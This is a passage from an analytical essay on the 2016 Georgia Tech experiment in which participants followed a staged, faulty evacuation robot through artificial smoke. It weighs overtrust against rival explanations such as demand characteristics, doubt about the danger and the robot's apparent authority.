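# Why people followed a faulty evacuation robot: rival explanations of the Georgia Tech smoke experiment

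## The experiment and the argument for overtrust

The Georgia Tech smoke experiment is a study in human-robot trust, a branch of robotics research on when people rely on robots and whether they do so too much or too little. Five researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta (Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner) presented it as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* at a conference in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2016. A robot guided people to a meeting room, in some cases badly. The researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke and watched which way people went when they came out. All 26 participants in the main part of the study followed the robot, although half of them had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier.

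The researchers described this as overtrust, meaning more trust than the robot deserved, and they have mostly kept to that description. Robinette, who ran the experiment for the doctorate he finished in December 2015, summarizes his work from those years as finding that people "tend to overtrust robots in these situations". Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still writes of people relying on robots "when they should not". Yet Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, conceded that whether trust played any part in the participants' decisions is "open to debate". Everyone agrees that the participants followed the robot, but there is disagreement about why.

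The group ran the study because they imagined stationing robots in high-rise buildings to point occupants towards exits in a fire. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, people often stay put when an alarm sounds, and they sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they already know. Wagner's slides for a talk, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of deaths at choke points. A robot that drew people to a less familiar door could save lives if they followed it. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) quotes Robinette as saying that the team had feared that people would trust the robot too little and thought they would have to prove it trustworthy.

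### From the entrance to the smoke

The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students with some tie to Georgia Tech, and paid them $10 each. They did not mention an emergency. Their cover story, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, was that participants would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a test on it. The researchers also told participants that they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. Participants therefore knew from the start that following the robot was part of their task.

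The team customised a Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research robot, and painted it in bright colours. A sign on its side read "Emergency Guide Robot" but stayed unlit during the walk to the room. The robot also had white arms for pointing, which came from earlier design studies. According to Wagner, people in those studies could not tell where to go from a robot's movement alone but easily understood directions from several arms. Participants in the smoke experiment are therefore unlikely to have misread where the robot was pointing.

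A hidden researcher drove the robot throughout, while it appeared to act on its own. Roboticists call this a Wizard-of-Oz design. It let the researchers stage the robot's mistakes and give every member of a group much the same one.

Each participant followed the robot from the entrance towards the meeting room. The robot led one group straight there, but with another it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before going on to the right one. The researchers then closed the door, leaving the participant inside with a survey about robots and a magazine article, which Wagner and colleagues describe as being about navigation. Meanwhile, they filled the hallway with non-toxic artificial smoke, which set off the building's alarm.

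A participant who opened the door now saw a smoky hallway with the robot in it, lit with red LEDs and with its arms raised. The arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, through a door the participant had never seen. The doorway the participant had come in through was in the other direction and was marked with exit signs. The researchers recorded which way the participant went and then asked them to fill in another survey.

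During the alarm, the robot pointed all 26 people in the main comparison to a back exit that led outside, although it had guided half of them badly on the way in. None of them came to harm by going there, so whether they were wrong to do so depends on what they knew at the time.

### What each group did

The main comparison had two groups of 13. The robot had led people in the Efficient condition directly to the meeting room, and had taken those in the Circuitous condition through the wrong room and round in circles. All 26 followed it in the smoke.

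Robinette told the journalist Selena Larson, in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*, that the team had expected people not to trust a robot that had just made a mistake, and had not necessarily expected them to follow even one that had done well. The Efficient group's behaviour was therefore also a surprise, and an explanation based only on how people treat a robot's past errors does not account for it.

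The published count of 26 out of 26 covers only the people who left the meeting room and faced the choice. Engadget, drawing on a report in New Scientist, states that 30 people started this part of the study, but two never left the room and the researchers removed two others. The two who stayed in the room while the alarm rang did not follow the robot, so including them lowers the figure to 26 of 28, or 93%, which is still very high.

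After everyone in both groups followed the robot, the researchers ran three small exploratory groups to find out what would stop people from following it. They called these conditions Broken Robot, Immobilized Robot and Incorrect Guidance.

Wagner's slides list five people in the Immobilized Robot condition and six in Incorrect Guidance. Subtracting these and the 26 in the main comparison from the total of 42 leaves five for Broken Robot. This matches a report in Computerworld, a trade news outlet, that five people followed the robot after seeing it break down. It also fits Wagner and colleagues' count of 29 people who had seen the robot fail in some way, since 13 from the main comparison plus 5, 5 and 6 from the other conditions makes 29. The four people missing from the main comparison were therefore not among the 42.

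The robot failed more obviously in the follow-up groups. For several participants, it stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Engadget mentions tests in which the robot seemed to break down during the simulated fire, which may describe the Immobilized Robot condition. In the Incorrect Guidance condition, the robot pointed during the alarm to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the entrance.

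| Group | People | How the robot failed | What participants did in the smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 13 | No failure | 13 followed |
| Circuitous | 13 | Wrong room and two circles on the way in | 13 followed |
| Broken Robot | 5 | Stopped; experimenter said it had broken down | 5 followed |
| Immobilized Robot | 5 | A breakdown | 5 followed or stood by the robot (by subtraction) |
| Incorrect Guidance | 6 | Pointed to a dark, blocked room during the alarm | 2 went into the room, 2 stayed beside the robot, 2 did neither |

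The entry for the Immobilized Robot group is an inference. Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure "followed or stood by" the robot. Thirteen were in the Circuitous condition, five in Broken Robot, and four in Incorrect Guidance, for which Larson gives a person-by-person breakdown. The remaining five make up the entire Immobilized Robot group.

The phrase "followed or stood by" covers two different behaviors. In Incorrect Guidance, two people stayed beside the robot instead of going where it pointed. They may have been deferring to it, or they may have seen that its directions made no sense and not yet decided what to do instead. If following means going where the robot points or leads, at most 25 of the 29 participants followed it (86%), and only two of the six in Incorrect Guidance did.

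The behavior of the same six people can also give the opposite impression. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* stresses that even when the robot pointed to a dark room, the majority did not leave safely by the way they had come in. This is true of four of the six, but four also stayed out of the dark room. According to the paper, as quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, having the robot err during the emergency was "the only method we found" of getting people not to follow it.

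Some press reports exaggerated the results. Computerworld wrote that all 26 people had seen the robot enter the wrong room, but only 13 had. It also wrote that participants followed the robot even though the researchers had told them it might be faulty, but only some of the 16 people in the exploratory conditions heard from an experimenter that it had broken down. Inverse's *Smart People Trust Dumb Robots in Emergencies* said that all 42 participants followed the robot to the far exit, but at least four did not go where it pointed. The press release may have encouraged that mistake, because it quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot's instructions, a few paragraphs before it describes people questioning them.

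These corrections matter for the argument because only 13 of the 26 people disregarded a failure when they followed the robot. The other 13 also followed it, but they had not seen it fail.

Wagner's group has since found the same behaviour in a larger sample. For *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), the researchers set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting participants, alone or in groups, and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. The paper reports that 95.28% followed. (No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the count probably leaves out a few participants.) The high rate of following in 2016 was therefore not an accident of a small sample, but a larger sample does not show why people followed.

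### Trust, following and overtrust

In everyday speech, following a guide and trusting a guide are nearly the same thing. The case for overtrust turns on keeping them apart.

The group uses a definition of trust that Wagner first set out in his 2009 dissertation. It defines trust as a belief, held by one agent (the trustor), that another (the trustee) will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk in a situation where the trustor has put something at stake. Wagner and his co-authors adapted it from two older definitions, one of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and the other of trust as an attitude towards a helpful agent. They preferred "belief" and "risk" because a programmer can express both as numbers and build them into a robot.

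Their standard illustration is the trust fall, a game in which one person leans backwards and a second person either catches them or does not. In Wagner's version, the person who leans back receives 12 if caught and 0 if they hit the floor. A person who stays upright receives 6, whatever the partner does.

Wagner and colleagues draw four conditions from examples of this kind, and a situation calls for trust only if it meets all of them:

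- The trustor's outcome depends on the trustee if the trustor takes the trusting action (leaning back), and only then.
- The other action (staying upright) gives about the same outcome whatever the trustee does.
- The outcomes fall in a fixed order: trust kept is better than no trust, and no trust is better than trust broken. In the example, 12 > 6 > 0.
- The trustor thinks it sufficiently probable that the trustee will keep trust.

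They add that the trustor must recognise that an alternative exists. They note that an onlooker may mistake a person's leaning back for trust when the person felt there was no other option.

The framework also includes a formula for risk, R = Σ L × p, where L is the loss the trustor would suffer from each thing the trustee might do and p is the probability that the trustee does it. In the trust fall, only one of the partner's actions causes a loss, so R is 12, the difference between being caught and being dropped, times the chance of being dropped. R is 1.2 if the faller puts that chance at one in ten, and 6 if the faller puts it at one in two. Each trustor compares R with a personal level of risk-aversion, θ, and takes the trusting action only if the risk is acceptable.

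In the smoke experiment, going where the robot points corresponds to leaning back, and leaving by the entrance corresponds to staying upright. A person whom the robot has just led into the wrong room should think it more likely to guide them badly again. This raises R, and beyond some point the person leaves by the entrance. Wagner and colleagues predicted this with some grounds, because participants in an earlier computer simulation of an office evacuation became much less willing to follow a robot after it had taken them by a roundabout route. The prediction failed completely in the real building.

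Following, by contrast, means going where the robot points or leads, for whatever reason, and an observer can see it. The group has not always distinguished following from trust. In *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, an earlier paper on the design of such robots, Robinette, Wagner and Howard measured trust as the probability that a person would follow the robot. By that measure, the smoke experiment found complete trust in both main groups, which leaves no separate question of whether people followed because they trusted the robot.

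The group's own data show why the measure overstates trust. In one of their online experiments, people steered through a maze on a screen for a cash bonus that shrank over time, and they could choose to have a robot guide them. After the robot guided them poorly in the first round, people tended to report trusting it less, but many chose it again for the second. Wagner and colleagues concluded from the participants' comments that those who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they considered it better than no guidance. Their movements on the screen would not have revealed that they were following the robot without trusting it.

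After the smoke experiment, the researchers asked participants whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, and 81% of those who answered said it did. (The figure fits both 21 people out of 26 and 34 out of 42.) Wagner and colleagues think these participants worked backwards, concluding that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. People often explain their own actions this way, and a question that links the act to the word "trust" makes the inference easy. But many of the 81% may have been reporting a belief they really had held in the corridor. A question asked afterwards cannot separate the two explanations, so the self-reports add little to what the behaviour already showed. The remaining fifth had apparently followed the robot too, but did not describe it as trust.

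Overtrust means trusting a robot more than it merits. In later work, the Georgia Tech researchers distinguished two ways this happens. People can think the robot is more capable or better intentioned than it is, or they can underestimate how much they have to lose.

The smoke was harmless and there was no fire, so a participant who suspected this and followed the robot because nothing was at stake had judged the risk correctly. The researchers can call that person overtrusting only by asking what he or she would have done in a real fire, a situation they did not observe. Wagner argued this way in Georgia Tech's press release, where he said that in a real fire the robot's directions could have endangered the people who obeyed them.

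Whether people overtrusted the robot depends on how much trust it merited. It is far from obvious that the Efficient group trusted it too much, since it had guided them once without error, carried a sign giving its purpose, and pointed to a real exit. The Circuitous group had more reason for doubt because the robot had gone wrong on its one trip with them, though it had eventually reached the right room. An experimenter had told the Broken Robot group that the robot did not work. The Incorrect Guidance group could see that it was pointing into a dark room full of obstacles. The case for calling the behaviour overtrust therefore gets stronger from one group to the next. Following was least common in the last group, which is not what we would expect if people would follow a robot anywhere, though six people are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

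In 2024, Wagner described overtrust as relying on robots when one should not. This sets a lower bar than a definition that requires a mistaken belief about the robot, because it refers only to conduct. By this definition, a person who follows a bad guide out of politeness has overtrusted it. That may be good enough for warning designers, since following a bad guide in a fire is equally dangerous whether the person is polite or credulous. But it does not help explain what the 42 participants were thinking, and a remedy for credulity may not stop people from following a robot out of politeness.

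### The argument in five premises

The researchers never set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but their definitions make it possible to reconstruct one. To get from "they followed the robot" to "they trusted it more than it merited", all of the following have to be true of the participants:

1. They judged the robot to be an unreliable guide.
2. They believed that they were in danger.
3. They acted in order to escape, and not in order to serve the study.
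4. They relied on the robot itself.
5. They knew of a better option.

If all five premises hold, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that people overtrusted the robot. A person trusts a machine more than their own evidence supports if they follow it while thinking it unreliable, fearing for their safety, wanting only to get out, having nothing but its directions to go on, and knowing a better way. Each rival explanation denies one of these premises.

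The judgement of unreliability can apply only to the 29 people who had seen a failure, 13 of whom were in the main comparison. According to Wagner and colleagues, most participants reported noticing the robot's early mistake, but that does not mean they concluded it would be a bad guide out of a burning building. The rival explanation is that they did not count the earlier failure against the robot because they saw finding a meeting room and pointing to a fire exit as different jobs. The 2016 paper comes close to this in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, which expresses concern that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after it had erred in a related task. This explanation would rule out overtrust only if participants were right to set the failure aside. If they should have taken it seriously, they misjudged the robot, which is one of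 the two routes to overtrust. The dispute therefore depends on whether a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room is good evidence that a robot's directions will be unreliable in a fire.

The premise that participants believed they were in danger follows from the definition of trust, which requires a person to have something at stake. The rival explanation is that participants doubted the danger, either because they suspected the emergency was staged or because they were confident that a university would not let them come to harm. Participants rated the emergency low for realism, which gives this explanation some support, and the researchers themselves raised it as one possibility in 2016.

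Participants may instead have followed the robot because they were taking part in a study. They were being paid, and the researchers had told them to follow the robot and that its guidance was being tested. Psychologists call cues that tell participants what behaviour is expected of them "demand characteristics", and it would be hard to design a stronger cue than an instruction to follow the robot, given perhaps a quarter of an hour earlier. The researchers themselves suggested that participants may have followed to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Someone with either motive could have followed the robot while thinking it useless, even if the smoke somewhat alarmed them.

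The researchers' own preferred explanation somewhat weakens the claim that participants relied on the robot itself. Georgia Tech reported their guess that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people under the time pressure of an emergency were more likely to trust. By Larson's account, participants gave similar reasons in the surveys, mentioning the "emergency guide" sign and saying they saw the robot as an authority. Robinette and colleagues had set out in their earlier paper to build a guide that looked and behaved like one. But a uniform carries authority because of the institution that issued it, and the robot's authority may also have come from the people behind it. If participants reasoned that the people running the study, or those responsible for the building, had put the robot there and knew where it would send them, then they were trusting those people, with the robot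 as the experimenters' proxy. That trust may have been entirely reasonable, and it was accurate in that one of those people was steering the robot.

The last premise, that participants knew of a better option, is the one Wagner and colleagues came to doubt most openly. Every participant had walked in through the entrance marked with an exit sign, so in one sense they all knew of it. But few noticed the sign during the emergency, and the hallway back to the entrance had smoke in it. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people in emergencies may fix on the single most obvious route, which here was the one the robot was pointing to. If participants did not realise that they had a choice, the robot would have worked much like an illuminated arrow on a wall, and the situation, they acknowledge, may not have met their own theory's conditions for trust at all.

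The argument for overtrust applies to a person only if all five premises are true of that person. A rival explanation needs only one premise to be false, and that premise can differ from person to person. Among the 13 people in the Circuitous condition, one may have thought the smoke was staged, another may have felt obliged to finish the task, and a third may have seen nothing in the corridor except the robot's lit-up arms. All three would be recorded as having followed the robot.

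## Whether the earlier failure counted against the robot

A premise of the argument for overtrust is that participants judged the robot to be an unreliable guide. This could be false even for those who watched it fail on the way to the meeting room. They may not have noticed the failure. They may have noticed it but thought that guiding people out of a fire was a different job from finding a meeting room. Or they may have assumed that someone had repaired or reset the robot while they were in the room.

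### Whether people noticed

Wagner and colleagues report that most participants noticed the early mistake, though "most" of 13 people could mean as few as seven. Some people also don't think badly of a robot that takes a detour. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports an on-screen forerunner of the smoke experiment, in which the robot took 58 people through and around another room before it reached the right one. Of those 58, 21 (36%) said it had done "a good job". When Robinette described the smoke experiment on American public radio, in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), he said only that the circuitous route took "a little bit longer".

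People can also be slow to see that a robot is lost. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes pilot tests with a simulated robot that circled an obstacle endlessly. Participants needed several loops to realise that it had failed. Another robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The smoke robot circled only twice, so the circling alone might have passed for normal behaviour, although entering the wrong room was a plainer error.

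A few of the 13 people in the Circuitous condition may therefore have followed the robot because they had not noticed its earlier failure. This cannot explain why people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it had broken down.

### The maze experiments

Two online experiments, including the cash-bonus maze already mentioned, gave the group its main evidence that people would hold a failure against the robot once they noticed it. The group recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Each participant played two rounds, with a different simulated maze in each, and chose whether to have a robot guide them before steering through the maze.

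The robot guided people in one of three ways. It went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. It performed the same way in both rounds, though participants did not know it would. In each experiment, the researchers recruited participants until 90 people had used the robot in the first round, 30 for each kind of guidance.

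After each round, participants were asked whether trust in the robot had led to their decision about using it. They could agree, disagree, or answer that trust had played no part. The researchers added the last option because some people in pilot studies thought that disagreeing meant they actively distrusted the robot.

In the money version, 106 people tried to earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero at 90. About 85% chose the robot for the first round. Self-reported trust then fell by 53% among those it guided badly and by 4% among those it guided well. Yet 70% of the people with a bad robot chose it again, compared with 83% of those with a good one, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the paper's count, 20 of the 60 people with a bad robot used it again without saying that they trusted it.

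The emergency version had 129 participants. The researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they found the exit before a countdown ended. The robot now had arms and a sign marking it as an emergency guide. Fewer people, about 70%, chose to use it at the start. Use fell by half after bad guidance but by only 3% after good guidance. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance.

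What people said matched what they did more closely in the emergency version than in the money version. Robinette and colleagues measured the match with φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no answers that reaches 1 when they always agree. In the second round, φ was 0.75 for the emergency version and 0.42 for the money version. The researchers concluded that a small bonus is a poor substitute for danger, because people have other reasons for taking part. Only about half of the participants in the money version ranked money as their main motive, and the rest split evenly between saving time and having fun.

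Participants also explained their choices in writing. Adding up the paper's counts for the two kinds of bad robot gives these reasons for choosing it again:

| Reason | Money version (42 people) | Emergency version (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| Better than going alone | 9 | 8 |
| Expected it to improve | 6 | 6 |
| Did not realise it had done badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly, so it seemed trustworthy | 0 | 2 |

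The counts are approximate because some people gave several reasons and the paper omits some comments. Still, most people who kept a bad robot did not dispute that it was a bad guide. In each version, roughly three in ten gave one of the last three reasons in the table, which are the only ones that conflict with the premise that people judged the robot unreliable.

The researchers expected the robot that stopped short of the exit to lose more trust than the one that took a detour, but they found no significant difference in either version. A detour reduced trust about as much as never reaching the exit, which makes it harder to argue that the smoke robot's detour was too minor to matter.

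### A different job

In April 2016, the security technologist Bruce Schneier posted about the smoke experiment in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, and his readers argued in the comments about whether the robot's earlier failure counted against it. Daniel wrote that an "Emergency Guide Robot" is not doing its main job when it takes someone to a meeting room, so doing that badly is no evidence of how it will perform in an emergency. Another reader, boog, replied that both jobs consist of guiding people from one place to another. A third, blake, compared the robot's sign to the words "The Infallible Toaster" on a toaster, and asked whether anyone expected better route-finding software to take over when the siren went off.

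Daniel's view has some merit, because the robot had to drive to a particular room on the way in, whereas in the smoke it only had to point. A robot that drives badly may still have the right information about exits. But a robot that enters the wrong room may have a faulty map, which could also put the exits in the wrong place. Participants could not tell whether they had seen bad driving or a faulty map.

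In the WUSF interview, Robinette drew a lesson similar to Daniel's. He said that people will generally believe a robot that says it can do something, and that a robot should tell them when it is doing a different task than they think.

The maze experiments cannot show whether people judge a robot separately on each task, because participants had the same task in both rounds. The on-screen forerunner of the smoke experiment is a better test. A simulated robot with an emergency sign led people to a meeting room, where they answered a question about how well it had guided them. They then read that a fire alarm was sounding, and they had 30 seconds to get out. If people treat finding a room and finding a fire exit as separate tasks, a detour on the way to the room should make little difference. But Robinette and colleagues found that 71% of the 56 people the robot had led straight to the room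 followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of the 58 it had taken the long way round.

That is a gap of 47 points, the same as the gap between good and bad robots in the emergency maze, where the robot failed in one emergency and offered help in another. The exact match is surely a coincidence, given how much else differed, but there is no sign here that people forgive a failure more easily when it happens outside an emergency. So the different-job reading is a poor general account of how people judge robots. It could still be true of people in the building, perhaps because the robot's sign lit up only for the alarm.

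People may also have counted the failure against the robot, but not enough to stop following it. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out 90% sure that the robot knows the way out. They think a robot that knows the way out would get lost looking for a meeting room one time in five, and one that doesn't would get lost four times in five. After watching it get lost, they should be 69% sure that it knows the way out, because the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4. This person would have taken the failure seriously and might still have followed the robot, so a record of who followed does not show a loss of confidence of that size.

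### Repaired or reset

Another of Schneier's readers, Jon, thought that people who saw the robot break down and then a human take charge might reasonably assume that someone had since fixed it. The robot they met in the smoke did appear to be working. Jon proposed a comparison with human guides who make the same mistakes, to see whether people would follow them again.

His reading fits the five people in the Broken Robot condition. It fits the 13 in the Circuitous condition much less well, because no one there stepped in or admitted that anything was wrong, so they would have had to imagine a repair to a fault nobody had mentioned. They might instead have thought the alarm had switched the robot into an emergency mode, but that is close to Daniel's view that the robot was now doing a different job.

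The earlier on-screen study offers some indirect evidence, since it mainly tested how a robot could regain trust after a detour. Robinette and colleagues had the robot apologise, or promise to do better, as soon as it reached the meeting room, but neither message made people significantly more likely to follow it. When the robot gave the same kinds of message during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. It also helped when the robot told people "This exit is closer", although the exit was about as far away as the marked one.

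Participants in the on-screen experiments therefore readily gave a failed robot another chance if they had a new reason to do so at the moment of choosing. In the smoke experiment, the robot's lit sign may have provided such a reason. However, an empty speech bubble above the on-screen robot did not significantly increase following, so drawing attention to the robot was not enough. But a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" conveys more than an empty bubble, and nobody has tested the smoke robot with its sign unlit.

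### Why the screen and the building gave opposite results

Chance does not plausibly explain why all 13 people in the Circuitous condition followed the robot. If each had been only 24% likely to follow, as in the on-screen version, the probability of that result would have been about one in a hundred million.

The passage that Schneier quotes from Georgia Tech's press release points to realism as the explanation. It says that people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes in simulations "without a realistic emergency scenario". Wagner suggests in his slides that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of trust. In their maze paper, Robinette and colleagues accept that someone taking part at home is unlikely to feel the adrenaline of a real emergency, but say it is difficult to know whether virtual or physical simulations come closer to how people would really behave.

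Realism is an awkward explanation for the group to use. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, a technical report on the same mazes, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had predicted that people would respond more strongly to a robot's performance in an emergency than when a bonus was at stake. The maze results matched that prediction. If realism explains the smoke result, danger must make people respond more to a robot's performance in a pretend emergency but less in a staged one. That could happen if real stress stops people from deliberating, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that people in emergencies may ignore a guide's reputation entirely. But participants gave the smoke emergency low scores for realism.

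The settings differed in other ways too. Before each round, the researchers asked maze participants whether they wanted the robot, which invited them to reconsider after a bad experience, but nobody asked people in the smoky corridor. Maze participants had also seen example outcomes in advance. In the emergency version, these showed that people with a bad robot typically did not survive, while about half of those without a robot did. Maze participants then did the same task twice, with no researcher present.

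Two of these differences, the example outcomes and the repeated task, cannot be essential, because the earlier on-screen experiment had neither and the detour still cut following by about two-thirds. Its participants were told that they could take any path and that their pay did not depend on their choice, which nobody told the people in the smoke. Again, no researcher was present. A marked exit was in clear view, and 85% of those who did not follow the robot took it.

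Timing may also have mattered. In the forerunner, people rated the robot's guidance and then went almost straight into the emergency. In the building, they first had to read an article and complete a survey. In his slides, Wagner raises the possibility that the memory of a robot's error fades quickly, and concludes that this affects the results "but not completely".

The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. They also cite Salem and colleagues, who found that people carried out a robot's odd request regardless of its earlier errors. In their maze paper, Robinette and colleagues point out that both were real-world experiments.

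People who had seen no failure also followed the robot more often in the building (100% of the Efficient condition) than on the screen (71% of the equivalent group). Whatever caused that difference may also have increased following in the Circuitous condition, without changing anyone's opinion of the earlier mistake.

### A robot that fails in one emergency and guides in another

Daniel proposed testing his own objection by making both situations emergencies. The robot would misdirect people in the building during a first alarm and guide them again during a second. Its job would be the same each time, so participants could not excuse the failure as part of some other task. If the robot stayed in view between the alarms, with its sign lit and nobody touching it, they would also have little reason to think someone had repaired it.

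The test needs two comparison groups. In one, the robot would guide people well in the first alarm, because a second alarm is likely to be less convincing for everyone, whatever the robot did earlier. In the other, the robot would guide people well in the first alarm, then badly to a meeting room before the second. Daniel would be right if people stopped following the robot after it failed in an emergency but still followed it after it got lost on the way to a room. If they followed it just as often in all three groups, the difference between guiding people to a room and guiding them in an emergency could not explain why they kept following it.

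The emergency maze was already an on-screen version of this test, and half of the people with a bad robot stopped using it. The closest test in the building was the Incorrect Guidance condition, but people there could see that the direction was bad, so they could reject it without considering the robot's earlier performance.

The full test would be difficult to stage because it needs two sham emergencies for each participant. Holbrook (2023), who also measures overtrust by whether people follow a robot, describes how hard it is to create one that is convincing, safe and acceptable to an ethics board. The researchers could pass the first off as a false alarm, but participants would then have less reason to fear the second.

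## Whether participants did what the study seemed to want

Participants may also have followed the robot because they were taking part in a study, whatever they thought of its guidance. Psychologists have worried about this for decades and usually discuss it in terms that Martin Orne of Harvard Medical School introduced. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that people who volunteer for an experiment take on a role and will put up with a great deal to play it well.

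### What people will do for an experiment

In Orne's simplest example, an experimenter asked some acquaintances for a favour and asked other people to take part in a brief experiment. Once they had agreed, the experimenter told both groups to do five push-ups. The people doing a favour typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to an experiment typically asked "Where?"

Orne wanted a task so dull or pointless that people would refuse it, because he planned to test whether hypnosis gives one person more control over another than ordinary waking life does. The experimenter gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away the participant's watch and promised to return "eventually". The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. In a more frustrating version, participants finished each sheet and then picked up a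 card with instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. Every card was the same. People still kept going for several hours, and afterwards said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but Orne never found a task that people would refuse.

Orne thought that participants cooperate because they want the study to succeed, and they often ask afterwards whether they have ruined it. So they try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find, and they tend to act in a way that supports it, mostly without deciding to. Orne called all the cues that convey the hypothesis to them "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, how researchers recruit people, the laboratory itself and everything the experimenter says. The procedure can be a cue too. If participants take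 the same test twice with a treatment in between, any student can see that the researchers expect a change.

A participant responding to demand characteristics acts on a guess about what the researchers want, and may do so without any order. This differs somewhat from obedience, which doesn't require any idea of what the study is about. It also differs from disbelief, because a person can think the building is on fire and still regard following the robot as the job they have been given, just as a shop assistant might stop to lock the till when an alarm goes off. Doubting the fire, or trusting the researchers to keep everyone safe, would make a participant less afraid, but demand characteristics could affect a frightened person as well.

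### The cues in the smoke experiment

Participants had many cues to what the study seemed to want. It paid them, instructed them to follow a robot whose guidance was being tested, and gave them a survey about robots and an article about navigation, which kept both subjects in their minds. When they opened the door, the same robot was outside, lit up and pointing. None of the published accounts mentions anyone telling them that the session was over or that they no longer needed to follow the robot.

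Some participants may also have heard about the experiment beforehand, since the researchers recruited at their own university. Wagner warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that word of a sham emergency can spread quickly on a campus, and he recommends running such experiments over only a few days and nights. A student who had heard about the smoke would have known that the experiment was about the robot.

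The researchers' main protection against this was surprise. They had not mentioned an emergency, and according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants did not know the true nature of the project. This answers one version of the objection, since participants could not have planned how to please the researchers in a fire they did not expect. But surprise does not cancel an earlier instruction, and it may even have made the purpose of the study easier to guess. Someone who has volunteered to help test a robot guide, and then finds it in a smoky corridor under a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot", has good reason to think that the real test has just begun.

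It is less clear what participants would have thought the researchers wanted. The team expected people to abandon a robot that had led them in circles, so if the 13 people in the Circuitous condition had guessed this and tried to oblige, they would have left by the entrance. Any of them who followed the robot to please the researchers must have guessed the hypothesis wrong. They could easily have done so, because each person saw only one version of the robot's performance and could not have known that the researchers were comparing good guides with bad ones. But someone the robot had led in circles twice might just as well have concluded that the researchers were testing whether people had the sense to ignore it.

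Orne expected an ambiguous purpose to produce mixed results, because participants would guess differently about what the study was for. He also thought that very obvious cues could backfire, since participants who realise what the experimenter wants may try especially hard to be honest. Neither happened in the corridor, where all 13 participants went the same way. That is hard to explain if each person was privately guessing the theory behind the study, and easier to explain if they were simply carrying on with the task the researchers had given them. The most plausible form of the demand explanation is therefore that participants followed the robot because they had agreed to and nobody had told them to stop.

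### Whether demand changes what people do

Experiments that manipulate people's expectations show that these can change what participants do as well as how they answer a questionnaire. A wish to please the researcher might therefore have influenced the route participants chose through the smoke. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a study in which participants typed better, and rated their keyboard more highly, when they were led to believe it was "research-based". The same paper includes a thought experiment about the illusion, in virtual reality, that an artificial body is one's own. The design gave away the hypothesis, and participants gave the answers it predicted even though they had not experienced the illusion.

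A related dispute concerns the rubber hand illusion, in which a person watches someone stroke a fake hand while feeling the same strokes on their own hidden hand, and may come to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Researchers sometimes measure the illusion indirectly to avoid relying on what people say they felt. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, argue that participants' awareness of the hypothesis can distort indirect measures too.

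In an earlier experiment, Orne tested his suspicion that some of the reported effects of sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds, came from the alarming way researchers treated their volunteers. He and a colleague had people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, so nobody was deprived of much. One group signed release forms and had a red "panic button". Another group of 10 had no button and were told they were control subjects. Everyone took tests from earlier deprivation research before and after the session. On 13 of the 14 measures that could be scored, the groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted, and six of the differences were significant at his lenient 10% threshold. For all the measures taken together, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about one in a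 thousand.

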